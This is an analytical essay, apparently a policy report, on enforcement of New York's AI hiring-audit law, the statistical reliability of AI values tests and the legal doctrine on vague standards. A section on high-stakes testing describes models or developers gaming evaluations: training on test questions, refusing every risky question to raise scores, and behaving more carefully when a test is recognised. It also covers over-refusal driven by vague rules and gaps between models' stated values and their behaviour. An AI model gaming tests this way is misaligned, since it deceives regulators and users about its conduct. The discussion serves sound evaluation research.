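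In the later collection, 53 per cent of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, which weakens the suspicion that employers publish only flattering results. The two findings differ less than they appear to, because an audit can report more than 20 ratios and is included in the 53 per cent if even one is below 0.8. Neither sample includes unpublished audits.

### Thirty-two companies, checked twice

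In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had looked at 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, sells these audits.)

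The 17 problems are only potential violations. The companies had already posted their audits, so DCWP did not need to discover a hidden tool or wait for a complaint. It still missed most of what the other reviewers saw, which suggests that it lacked technical skill. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time had told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. A lack of resources does not fully explain the weak enforcement, however, because DCWP also had not used its own enforcement workbook for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

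DCWP's reliance on complaints was a separate weakness. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. A better phone line would help only a little, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't know to complain. DCWP received few complaints and took this as a reason to think that violations were not widespread.

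Sources disagree about whether DCWP has to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement permissible but rare. DCWP can at least read employers' public websites, as it did with the 32 companies.

Even if DCWP had experts and a working complaints line, employers would still have discretion over whether the law covers their tools. To prove that a company needed an audit, an official would have to show how much weight its recruiters give to a score, and the company could then lower that weight. Wright and colleagues propose covering every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. They also want employers to file audits in a common public repository, so that DCWP could spot an overdue audit without searching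 thousands of websites.

### Changes in 2026

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

The city's new administration may do more to enforce the law. Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now runs DCWP, and the agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, names algorithmic decisions as one of the agency's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's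 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It is unclear whether these changes have led to any penalties under Local Law 144.

The new staff could remedy the lack of expertise and perhaps the dependence on complaints, but they can't change which tools the law covers. So far, the New York City Council has ordered more research through *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

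*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different approaches of two states. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on any legally protected group. The Illinois law prescribes no formula, so an employer can't be sure in advance how large a gap between men and women is lawful. But if a court finds the effect discriminatory, the employer can't satisfy the law by publishing the figure and continuing to use the tool.

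## Whether values tests measure the values

Two auditors who apply New York City's formula to the same data should get the same impact ratio. A score for a chatbot's values is less certain, because it depends on which questions the tester draws and who grades the answers. Reliability is how consistently repeated tests, or different graders, score the same system. Validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. Values tests have problems with both, but the reliability problems are easier to calculate and fix.

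### The luck of the draw

China's pass mark of 90 per cent applies to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, so chance can decide whether a model close to the mark passes. A model that would answer 89 per cent of a very large question bank acceptably should fail, but with a sample of 1,000 it would pass about one time in six. It would give 890 acceptable answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, and it needs 900 to pass. A model with a true rate of 91 per cent would fail about one time in eight.

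A company that tests itself could draw a new sample after each failure. With three tries, the 89 per cent model has a 42 per cent chance of passing at least once. The Chinese standard makes this harder by requiring 90 per cent on two samples, one graded by people and the other by software. If the samples were independent and the graders perfect, the model would pass both about one time in 35.

Larger samples also help. With 10,000 questions, the 89 per cent model would pass less than one time in a thousand. A tester could instead keep 1,000 questions and require a score of 91.6 per cent. A model with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would then have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but a model with a true rate of 91 per cent, which should pass, would fail almost three times in four.

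The questions also have to differ in substance. If a tester uses a system like the Ivannikov Institute's to reword 100 questions into 1,000 prompts, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the tester has only 100 independent pieces of evidence. The 89 per cent model would then pass nearly half the time.

Setting a separate pass mark for each value requires many more questions. The Russian test in the earlier example has ten questions for each of the decree's seventeen values. If the pass mark for each value were nine out of ten, a model that answers only 80 per cent of family questions acceptably would still pass on family more than a third of the time. A model that answers 95 per cent of questions acceptably on every value would pass on all seventeen only about one time in five.

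Few test developers report how much chance could have affected the scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Two graders, two results

So far the graders have made no mistakes. Let v be the true share of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that a grader catches, and f the share of good answers that the grader wrongly fails. The measured pass rate is then:

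1 − [v × s + (1 − v) × f]

Suppose two laboratories test a model with the same questions and the same pass mark of 90 per cent. If 12 per cent of the model's answers are bad, its true pass rate is 88 per cent, so it should fail.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad answers caught (s) | 70% | 95% |
| Share of good answers wrongly failed (f) | 1% | 5% |
| Measured pass rate of this model | 90.7% | 84.2% |
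| Highest true share of bad answers that still passes | 13.0% | 5.6% |
| Measured score that matches a true rate of 90% | 92.1% | 86.0% |

The model passes at the lenient laboratory and fails at the strict one. The strict laboratory is right to fail this model, but it would also fail one with 94 per cent good answers, which would score 89.6.

Real graders can be even stricter. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, people regraded 500 answers that a judge model had graded. They considered 314 of them safe, but the judge had flagged 43 of those as unsafe, a false-alarm rate of nearly 14 per cent. It missed only 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. At that false-alarm rate, a model that never gave a bad answer would score 86 per cent and fail. All 43 answers began with a refusal and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of why the request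 was dangerous. Ordinary questions would presumably cause fewer false alarms, but a values test would include many harmful requests like these.

A tester who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 1978 formula to do this. In the notation used here, the true share of bad answers is (m − f) / (s − f), where m is the measured share. The formula gives 12 per cent for both laboratories. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the score, as in the last row of the table.

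People have to grade some of the answers themselves to learn the error rates, and a small sample makes those estimates less certain. Suppose they grade 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the test has 1,000 questions. To limit to 5 per cent the risk of passing a model whose true rate is 90 per cent, the formula from Feng and colleagues would require a score of about 94.3 per cent from the lenient laboratory and 89.7 per cent from the strict one.

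Having people do all the grading may be simpler. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. None of the seven judge models was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than a score from people grading test answers directly with the same effort. On another benchmark, a judge model was accurate enough.

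Both methods assume that each answer has a correct grade. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human disagreement as absent or already resolved. But if a test gives the open answer to the unhappy wife's question a failing grade, Marta would count that as catching a violation, and Tomas would count it as a false alarm. Nobody can calculate the error rates until someone decides which of them is right.

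### How far people agree

How much graders agree depends heavily on what they are judging. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences written out. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, with a kappa of 0.92. They agreed much less on the right decision, with a kappa of about 0.32, and any two of them gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time. The three legal experts who applied China's list of forbidden content fell in between, with a kappa of 0.61.

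People also disagree more about borderline cases than about extreme ones. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle-to-high range, such as one asking which objects academic papers most often document in self-harm. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But these traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained 27 per cent. A test made up of easy questions can therefore miss disagreement, as in the earlier case of the violent husband.

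*D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language, found that people from different regions, or with different moral values, tend to label the same text differently. For a law about a country's traditions, it may be reasonable to use only graders from that country. The agency would still have to choose which citizens to ask, and graders who all come from one ministry or one church might agree closely without representing the country.

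Fundamental rights are no easier to grade. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had two graduate students score 100 answers on a scale from 1 (strongly rejects a limit on rights) to 5 (strongly endorses it). They gave the same score to 56 per cent of the answers and were within one point of each other on 95 per cent. Most of their disagreements were small, but if a pass mark fell between their two scores, one student would pass an answer that the other failed.

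A detailed rubric helps raters agree. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gave people a specific violation to look for in each chatbot answer, and pairs of them agreed on 88.9 per cent of the answers. A judge model agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time.

### Judge models as graders

That is the best case for judge models, which are cheap enough to grade thousands of answers. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a slightly lower but still respectable kappa of 0.64 between a judge model and human graders on the safety of answers in South Asian languages. Many of the disagreements were over borderline cases.

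A judge can agree well with human graders and still be closer to one grader's standard than another's. In the study on human rights, the judge gave the same score as one student 80 per cent of the time and as the other 62 per cent. The two students agreed with each other less often than the judge agreed with either of them. An agency that used this judge would be adopting the first student's standard for the whole country.

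Judge models can also disagree with each other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, compared six judges using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that can be read like kappa. When the requests were about violence and similar harms, the judges' alpha in English was 0.90 for whether the model had refused, but 0.03 for the answer's cultural sensitivity, which is much closer to what a values law requires.

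The same study shows why a simple percentage of agreement can mislead. On answers about finance and other regulated subjects, the judges agreed 74 per cent of the time about safety, but their alpha was slightly below zero. Most of them called nearly everything safe, so they would often have agreed by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 used a different standard from the others and called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that an AI should not give such advice at all.

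Wording and language can also change a judge's verdict. One judge passed an English answer that lacked a warning but failed the Hindi translation for lacking it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. If this happened to the lenient grader in the table, it would catch 46 per cent of bad answers instead of 70, and a developer could raise the same model's score from 90.7 to 93.6 per cent just by changing its tone.

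### The same question in another format

Scores can change even when the grading is automatic. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. A model could therefore look closer to Nigerian or to German opinion depending on whether "strongly agree" came first.

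Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known finding that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. The original study had forced the model to choose which country's people to save. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time. A tester could therefore make a model appear to have alien values, or not to have them, by removing or adding one option.

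Scores seem to be more stable when the questions are realistic. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a standard values questionnaire and with scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit, using five wordings of the instructions. Across wordings, scores varied by an average of 9.3 per cent for the questionnaire and 2.5 per cent for the scenarios. Khan and colleagues also do not go as far as calling these tests fundamentally invalid, but a score from a single format is weak evidence of a model's values.

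### What a reliable score leaves out

A proxy, such as the number of times a chatbot mentions counselling, can be perfectly reliable without showing that the model respects families. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while covering too little of what it is meant to measure. Detailed rubrics help graders agree, but they carry the same risk because each added detail replaces part of the value with someone's interpretation of it.

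The research benchmarks that an agency might borrow often have this weakness. The 29 experts who worked with Bean and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but 48 per cent of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one of their examples. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. (The experts sometimes disagreed too, with an average kappa of 0.52 on the papers that two of them reviewed.)

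A test may also cover only some of the values on a list. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from different countries, then grouped the countries and the models by six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six hardly better than chance. If this holds for other values, a Russian test made mostly of history questions would reveal little about mercy.

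Multiple-choice questions narrow the test further. If the only options are "stay" and "leave", a model cannot tell the unhappy wife that either choice can be responsible. *D2VBench* (2026) argues that such options compress value dilemmas. It makes the same criticism of a benchmark that lets models write freely but assigns each answer to one of two opposing references. Russia's draft would have the institute compare answers with reference data, so its test could have this problem even with open-ended questions.

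### Saying and doing

Models' descriptions of their values often differ from their behavior. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and formed five clear traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to natural user requests. Judge models rated these responses, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same traits.

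The average correlation between questionnaire scores and people's ratings was 0.09, close to none. It was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below average for caution based on its own answers, but slightly above average in people's ratings. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

For the trait that covers adapting to and engaging with users, the questionnaire results matched the judge models' ratings fairly well (0.53) but matched human ratings much less well (0.18). This difference comes from one statistical test of 25 models, so it is only suggestive. If the difference is real, a company could compare its model's questionnaire results with a judge model's ratings, find good agreement and still be wrong about what users see.

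The gap appears in other formats too. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between models' questionnaire answers and their choices in scenarios, although both formats used fixed options. The correlation for people was 0.41, so models are not unusual in this. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which covered 4,941 scenarios, the dialogue models wrote often did not match their stated values, even when they reasoned about those values first. Huang and colleagues also cite research in which models avoided openly biased text but still made biased decisions when acting as agents. A company would learn little from a questionnaire about how its assistant would send emails or rank tenants.

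A model can also reach the expected verdict for reasons that people would not give. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared people's and models' judgments of 500 moral cases. Their verdicts often matched, but the models weighed considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises differently. Suppose a chatbot advises the unhappy wife to stay because divorce is expensive. Marta would pass the answer, but the same chatbot might advise a rich woman to leave.

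### When the result matters to the developer

No developer in these studies stood to lose a licence or a contract over the results. When a law attaches such consequences to a test, developers have a reason to raise their scores whether or not their models' values improve. The simplest way is to train the model on the test questions. A model can learn the approved reply to a published question about a woman who has been married for eleven years and still answer badly when another woman says she has been married for nine.

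The Chinese standard from TC260 suggests that companies use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible because it fixes known faults, but the standard doesn't tell companies to keep those questions separate from the ones that count toward the pass mark. Using questions from existing examinations creates a milder form of the same problem, since Bean and colleagues warn that a model may have seen them in its training data.

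A model can also score well by refusing anything risky. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are contentious, and a model scores 88 per cent because it answers 120 of those badly and everything else well. If its developer trains it to refuse all 200, it scores 100 per cent, but its users lose 80 good answers. A limit on refusals prevents this only if the questions it covers are contentious too.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Test questions tend to be short and tidy, while real users make spelling mistakes and raise a subject after an hour of talking about something else. A model could learn to be more careful with tidy questions without anyone intending it. A developer could also send the tester's requests to a stricter version of the model. Russia's institute would reach models through an API, so developers could probably tell which requests came from the institute.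 Testers can make both problems less likely by using ordinary accounts and questions that resemble real users' messages.

Finally, developers may change a model after the test, and small changes are hard to detect with new questions. If a tester draws a fresh sample of 1,000 questions each time, two scores near 90 per cent must differ by about 2.6 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Reusing the old questions reveals smaller changes, but the developer may have trained on them by then.

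### Public, secret and rotating questions

How much of this a developer can do depends partly on who sees the questions. The FSB and Russian companies disagreed about who should see the questions in Yandex's dataset.

| Question bank | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Developers know what the state expects, and anyone can point out a bad question | Developers can train on the questions |
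| Secret | A high score is harder to get by memorising answers | Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes or political bias |
| Rotating | New questions test the model, and the public can see the old ones | One year's questions may be harder than the next year's |

A question bank stays secret only until its first use if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can record every question the tester sends. The developer doesn't learn the reference answers, but it can write good replies to the questions and train the model on those. An institute could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would have to hand over a copy.

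The best choice for a values test is probably rotation, in which the tester uses new questions each time and publishes them afterwards with the reference answers and the reasons for them. Keeping a few old questions would show whether the new set was harder. Comparing scores would also help to detect training on the test. If a model gets 98 per cent on published questions and 88 per cent on new ones about the same subjects, its developer has probably taught it the answers.

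Rotating the questions is expensive, because people have to write and review new ones every year. It also works only if the criteria stay public. It is reasonable to give a developer unfamiliar questions about families if the developer knows what the tester means by a strong family.

### What a flawed test can still do

Defenders of testing can answer that most of these errors matter only near the pass mark. A model with 40 per cent bad answers would score about 71 per cent with the lenient grader and 59 per cent with the strict one, and a lucky sample of 1,000 questions wouldn't raise either score to 90. People and judge models also agree most about the worst content. A test can therefore keep a chatbot that praises terrorism off the market, even if it can't distinguish one with 89 per cent good answers from one with 91. Without a test, an official would have to decide from a few examples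 and a general impression, which would probably be less reliable.

This is a good argument for testing whether a model produces content that nearly everyone recognises as bad, much of which is already illegal. It gives less support to certifying that a model respects traditional values, because people disagree about what would count as a gross violation of a value such as "collectivism". A ministry that wants only to exclude the worst models could set a lower pass mark and describe the test as a check for prohibited content.

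### Better tests

Reporting a margin of error takes almost no extra work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends statistical methods that show how precise a model's score is. The lenient laboratory's 90.7 per cent has a margin of about 1.8 points either way from sampling alone. An agency could treat any result within that margin of the pass mark as undecided and ask more questions. The margin does not cover the grader's mistakes, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends also reporting the grader's error rates, how the tester measured them and whether the score corrects for them.

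Using several independent graders can reduce errors, but less than one might expect. If three strict graders from the earlier table vote on every answer and their mistakes are unrelated, false alarms nearly disappear and the model's score rises from 84.2 to 87.4 per cent, close to its true 88. But three lenient graders would still give it 90.6 per cent and pass it, because each misses so many bad answers that two of them often miss the same one. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that carefully chosen panels of judge models were more reliable than single judges but still sensitive to superficial features of the answers. A panel should therefore include people, preferably with different views.

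The Chinese standard requires people who label training data to be trained and pass an assessment, and someone other than the labeller must review the labels. Its section on testing a model's answers has no such rule for graders, although it would be easy to add one.

The Chinese standard requires retests after important updates. Between those retests, unannounced checks through ordinary accounts would show whether users are getting the model that passed the test.

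The most useful improvement may be to publish the graders' disagreements. In the earlier example of 100 family questions, averaging Marta's score of 80 with Tomas's 100 would give the chatbot 90, a common pass mark, and hide why the graders disagreed. If the institute published both scores and the 20 answers they disagreed on, developers could see which view of the family each score reflects. The ministry would then have to choose openly between those views before it could register or reject the model.

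## Vague standards, fair notice and accountability

Publishing the graders' scores would show a ministry that Marta and Tomas disagree about families. But the legislature could have chosen between their views before anyone tested a chatbot. A legislature can have respectable reasons to delegate such a choice. The main objection is that people must then obey a law before they can find out what it means.

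### When a rule is worth its cost

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In Kaplow's terms, a rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or agency judges what they did. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on careless driving is a standard. (China's technical standard for chatbots, with its 31 risks and its pass mark, consists largely of rules in this sense.)

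Rules usually take more work to create than standards, because somebody has to study the subject in advance. Applying a standard usually takes more work, since everyone who wants to comply has to guess what it requires or pay for advice, and a judge has to decide what it requires in each case. A rule is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when the same situation recurs often.

Suppose a ministry spent $500,000 writing detailed criteria for advice about marriage, and grading each answer by them then cost $1. A law that mentioned only "a strong family" would cost $20,000 to draft, but paying an expert to judge each answer would cost $50. The detailed criteria would be cheaper overall after about 9,800 answers. If people graded 1,000 answers for each of China's 1,245 filed services, they would grade more than 1.2 million in total.

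The condition seems to hold easily for chatbots, but with two complications. The first is that people who ask the same question can be in very different situations. Of the thousands of women who may ask whether to leave their husbands, one has a violent husband, another is caring for a dying one, and a third is writing a novel. A rule that a chatbot must suggest counselling first would suit many of them but endanger the woman with the violent husband. This is only a limited objection to rules, because Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as separate from when its content is decided, so the ministry could add an exception for violence and still have a rule. It would make sense to write exceptions for common situations and leave rare ones to a grader's judgment.

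Developers interpret the law, and each chatbot then applies one interpretation to millions of conversations. The amount that detailed criteria save on legal advice therefore depends on the number of developers, not conversations. Russia expects to register only a few models in spring 2027, so detailed criteria would save its developers less in total than they save China's. However, a developer's mistake also recurs in millions of conversations, which is a good reason to settle common questions early.

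Kaplow's analysis works best when a law leaves out details that research can supply, such as how much of a chemical is poisonous. Someone has to choose whether a couple who stay together unhappily count as a strong family, because research can't settle the question. A legislature may avoid that choice even when a rule would be easy to write.

### Speed and compromise

Another argument for delegation is that technology changes faster than statutes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give this as one reason to have private auditors check the safety and security of advanced AI. They do not want to rely entirely on governments having the expertise, staff and speed to do this.

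But new technology mostly changes how to test a model. A method for grading written answers may not work for a model that speaks or sends emails, while "dignity" means the same thing in each case. Rapid technological change is therefore a good reason to let experts choose and update the test, but a weaker reason to let them define the value.

Vague wording also helps groups that disagree with each other pass a law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Endowment for Arts v. Finley* (1998) describes how this happened with American arts funding. In 1989 members of Congress objected to two exhibitions funded through the National Endowment for the Arts, one of homoerotic photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe and one that included a photograph of a crucifix in urine. Some wanted to abolish almost the whole agency, while others wanted to forbid grants for work that denigrated a religion or an ethnic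 group.

In 1990 Congress passed a compromise telling the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when it judged artistic merit. The agency never officially defined decency. It chose panels of assessors with varied backgrounds and tastes, and considered that enough to comply. Its chairman told Congress that no single person was wise enough to apply the clause.

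That compromise worked partly because the panels did not have to settle what decency meant. They were choosing among many applications, and decency was only one of several considerations. A values test with a pass mark makes such questions harder to avoid, because someone has to mark the answer to the unhappy wife as acceptable or not.

### How clear a law has to be

The case against vague law has five steps:

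1. People and companies must be able to find out what the law requires of them.
2. A value phrase alone does not tell them.
3. The body that supplies the meaning may be unelected, secretive or self-interested.
4. Its decisions may therefore be arbitrary.
5. Companies that can't predict its decisions will restrict their products more than the law requires.

Courts accept that laws must be clear but do not demand much clarity. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) arose from a demonstration by about 200 people beside an Illinois high school over its treatment of Black students. Police arrested 40 of them. Richard Grayned was fined $25 under an ordinance against wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session, and he argued that these words were too vague.

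The Court named three harms of vague laws. They can punish people who had no fair warning. They leave basic policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries, who may decide arbitrarily. And when a vague law touches on speech, people also avoid saying things that the law allows.

The Court nevertheless upheld the noise ordinance, though it called the question close. The ordinance applied only next to a school and during school hours. A prosecutor had to show that the noise was wilful and that it had interfered, or was about to interfere, with normal school activity. The Court contrasted this with a Cincinnati ordinance against gathering on the pavement in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by, which it had struck down a year earlier because annoyance was completely subjective.

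The difference between the two ordinances helps in judging value requirements. A teacher can see whether a class has stopped working, and graders can usually recognise instructions for a terrorist attack. Harm to the "national image", on China's list of risks, is closer to annoyance because it depends on who is reading. Mercy and collectivism, on Russia's list, are too, unless someone publishes criteria for them.

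The European Court of Human Rights requires laws to be clear enough that people can foresee the consequences of an action "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", with a lawyer's help if necessary. It set out this test in *The Sunday Times v. The United Kingdom (No. 1)* (1979), in which a newspaper challenged a court order that stopped it from publishing an article about how the drug thalidomide had come to injure hundreds of children. The order rested on the law of contempt of court, which judges had developed over many cases.

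Most of the judges thought contempt law was foreseeable enough, but the newspaper won because the order restricted free expression unnecessarily. Evrigenis (1979), in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Evrigenis*, agreed with the result but thought the restriction, as Britain's highest court had justified it, was not "prescribed by law". So even judges can disagree about whether a law is clear enough. A clear law can also restrict speech too much, so better definitions would not answer every objection to a value requirement.

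The European test doesn't bind China or the United States, and Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, but the test is still a sensible standard for companies that can afford lawyers. Lawyers can draw on decades of judgments when advising on European fundamental rights, but for Russia's seventeen values they have an unranked list. China's duty to uphold core socialist values also covers users, who rarely consult a lawyer before using an AI service.

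In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. The American ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments in a model has both problems. Intent is a familiar legal idea, though hard to prove, but it is less clear what makes a judgment partisan.

### Who supplies the missing meaning

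Whether a delegated body makes policy or only applies it matters more than whether it is elected. Judges are unelected in many countries, and an elected politician would not necessarily be better at grading 1,000 answers. In *Grayned*, it counted in the ordinance's favour that the city council had made the basic policy choices itself. In *Meroni*, the EU's top court similarly limited the discretion that an institution can delegate to a private body.

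The objection to secrecy is stronger if the criteria are secret as well as the test questions, because outsiders can't correct a definition they have never seen.

Self-interest can make a body's standards more lenient or more strict. A developer that helps to write a test may want an easy one, or one that suits its own model better than its rivals'. An official who would be blamed for a scandal may want a test that is stricter than necessary. Even when both are honest, these interests can affect how they interpret a phrase as vague as "a strong family".

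### Changing the standard afterwards

The *Fox* case shows how a vague standard can lead to arbitrary enforcement even when an agency has published guidance. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on "indecent" material in American broadcasting. Under its 2001 guidance, brief or passing references were less likely to count as indecent. In 2002 and 2003 two celebrities swore during live award shows on Fox, and in 2003 an ABC police drama showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds.

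In 2004, in a case about another broadcaster, the FCC decided for the first time that a single swear word could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to programmes that had aired before that decision. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million in total.

The Court set aside the FCC's decisions against both networks because neither had received fair notice. The government argued that ABC should have known the rule from a 1960 statement that showing nudes on television might raise a serious question. The Court found that statement too isolated and ambiguous to support such a fine, especially since the FCC had once called a 30-second shot of nude buttocks "very brief" and found it acceptable.

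Fox had paid no fine, and the FCC promised not to hold the broadcasts against it. The Court also found this insufficient, because the FCC still had the legal power to count the broadcasts as earlier offences and its findings could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. An agency enforcing a value requirement could similarly harm a developer's reputation without a fine by publicly declaring that its model disrespects the family.

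The Court left the FCC free to change its policy and did not decide whether the new policy was constitutional. An agency can therefore tighten a vague standard, but it must give notice of the change before punishing anyone under it.

An institute that tests AI systems could change its standard without noticing. If it replaced the model that grades chatbots' answers with a newer one that happened to be stricter, a chatbot that had passed the previous year could fail, even though neither the chatbot nor the published criteria had changed. The institute could check for this by regrading old answers with the new model, and announce any difference before putting that model into use.

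### Why companies restrict too much

A company deciding whether its chatbot should answer a risky question compares a small gain with a large possible loss. Suppose answering earns the company one cent, and a forbidden answer would cost it $10,000. The company then does better by refusing whenever the chance that the regulator will object is above one in a million. If the criteria are clear, it can be nearly certain that most political questions are safe to answer. If they are vague, it can seldom be that certain, so it refuses and loses very little, even when the user would have received a good answer.

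There is some evidence that vague standards discourage lawful speech. In the *Fox* litigation, a lower court found "ample evidence" that the FCC's vague policy had discouraged lawful broadcasts. The U.S. Supreme Court later vacated that ruling without deciding the point. The Chinese chatbots that refused to help organise people in support of the government may be another example, although ordinary training could also explain their refusals.

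Vague law can also have the opposite effect where officials hardly enforce it. In New York, for example, employers could decide that the hiring law did not apply to them. Vague law therefore leads to unnecessary refusals only where penalties are heavy and officials are likely to impose them. A regulator could reduce these refusals without defining the standard, for instance by letting a developer correct a first mistake without punishment.

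### When the state buys or funds

Courts accept vaguer wording in conditions on public funding than in criminal laws. In *Finley*, four performance artists challenged the decency clause after the arts agency refused their grant applications. The Court conceded that the clause's terms were "undeniably opaque" and could cause serious problems in a criminal law. But it upheld the clause, reasoning that the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally severe when the government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign".

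An artist who doesn't get a grant can still show her work, while someone who breaks a criminal law may go to prison. The agency also had to turn down most applications, including many good ones, so it could not avoid subjective choices. The Court added that if "decency" were too vague for this purpose, "excellence" would be too, and countless scholarships and prizes would be unlawful.

The ruling has limits that matter for AI contracts. Congress had made decency a consideration, not a requirement. A few years earlier, the agency had imposed a stricter condition, making artists certify in writing that they would not use its money for work it might consider obscene. A federal court struck down that certification as too vague, and the agency did not appeal. The neutrality terms in American AI contracts are more like the certification than the decency clause, because they bind the vendor, who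 may have to pay if the government ends the contract.

A government that buys a chatbot for its own staff is a customer as well as a patron, so it has a stronger claim to choose what the chatbot does than to control the art it funds for the public. A court might therefore let an agency prefer a neutral model, but be more doubtful about charging a vendor for failing to meet an undefined standard of neutrality.

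The Court also warned in *Finley* that it would face a different case if the government used grants to penalise disfavoured views, or if a subsidy had a coercive effect. An AI contract could come closer to that case if the developer sells one model to everybody and has to retrain it to satisfy the government, because the government's condition then also changes the answers that private users get. If a special system prompt is enough to satisfy the government, other customers may notice no change.

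The state's power as a customer is closest to its power as a lawmaker when a seller has few other customers. A rule that state schools may use only approved models would affect the Russian company with the homework helper almost as much as a ban if those schools brought in 95 per cent of its revenue. If they brought in only 5 per cent, losing them would be like missing out on a grant.

The state also offers some rewards for passing that no private patron could. In Russia, approved developers may train on copyrighted works without the owners' consent. A developer that fails the test loses that exemption from copyright law as well as money, which makes the test's vagueness harder to excuse.

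### Who appoints and pays the tester

These arguments lead to five questions about any delegated body:

1. Who appoints and pays it?
2. Does it publish its criteria and its reasons?
3. Can someone appeal against its decision?
4. Do its past decisions bind it?
5. Can a second body repeat the test?

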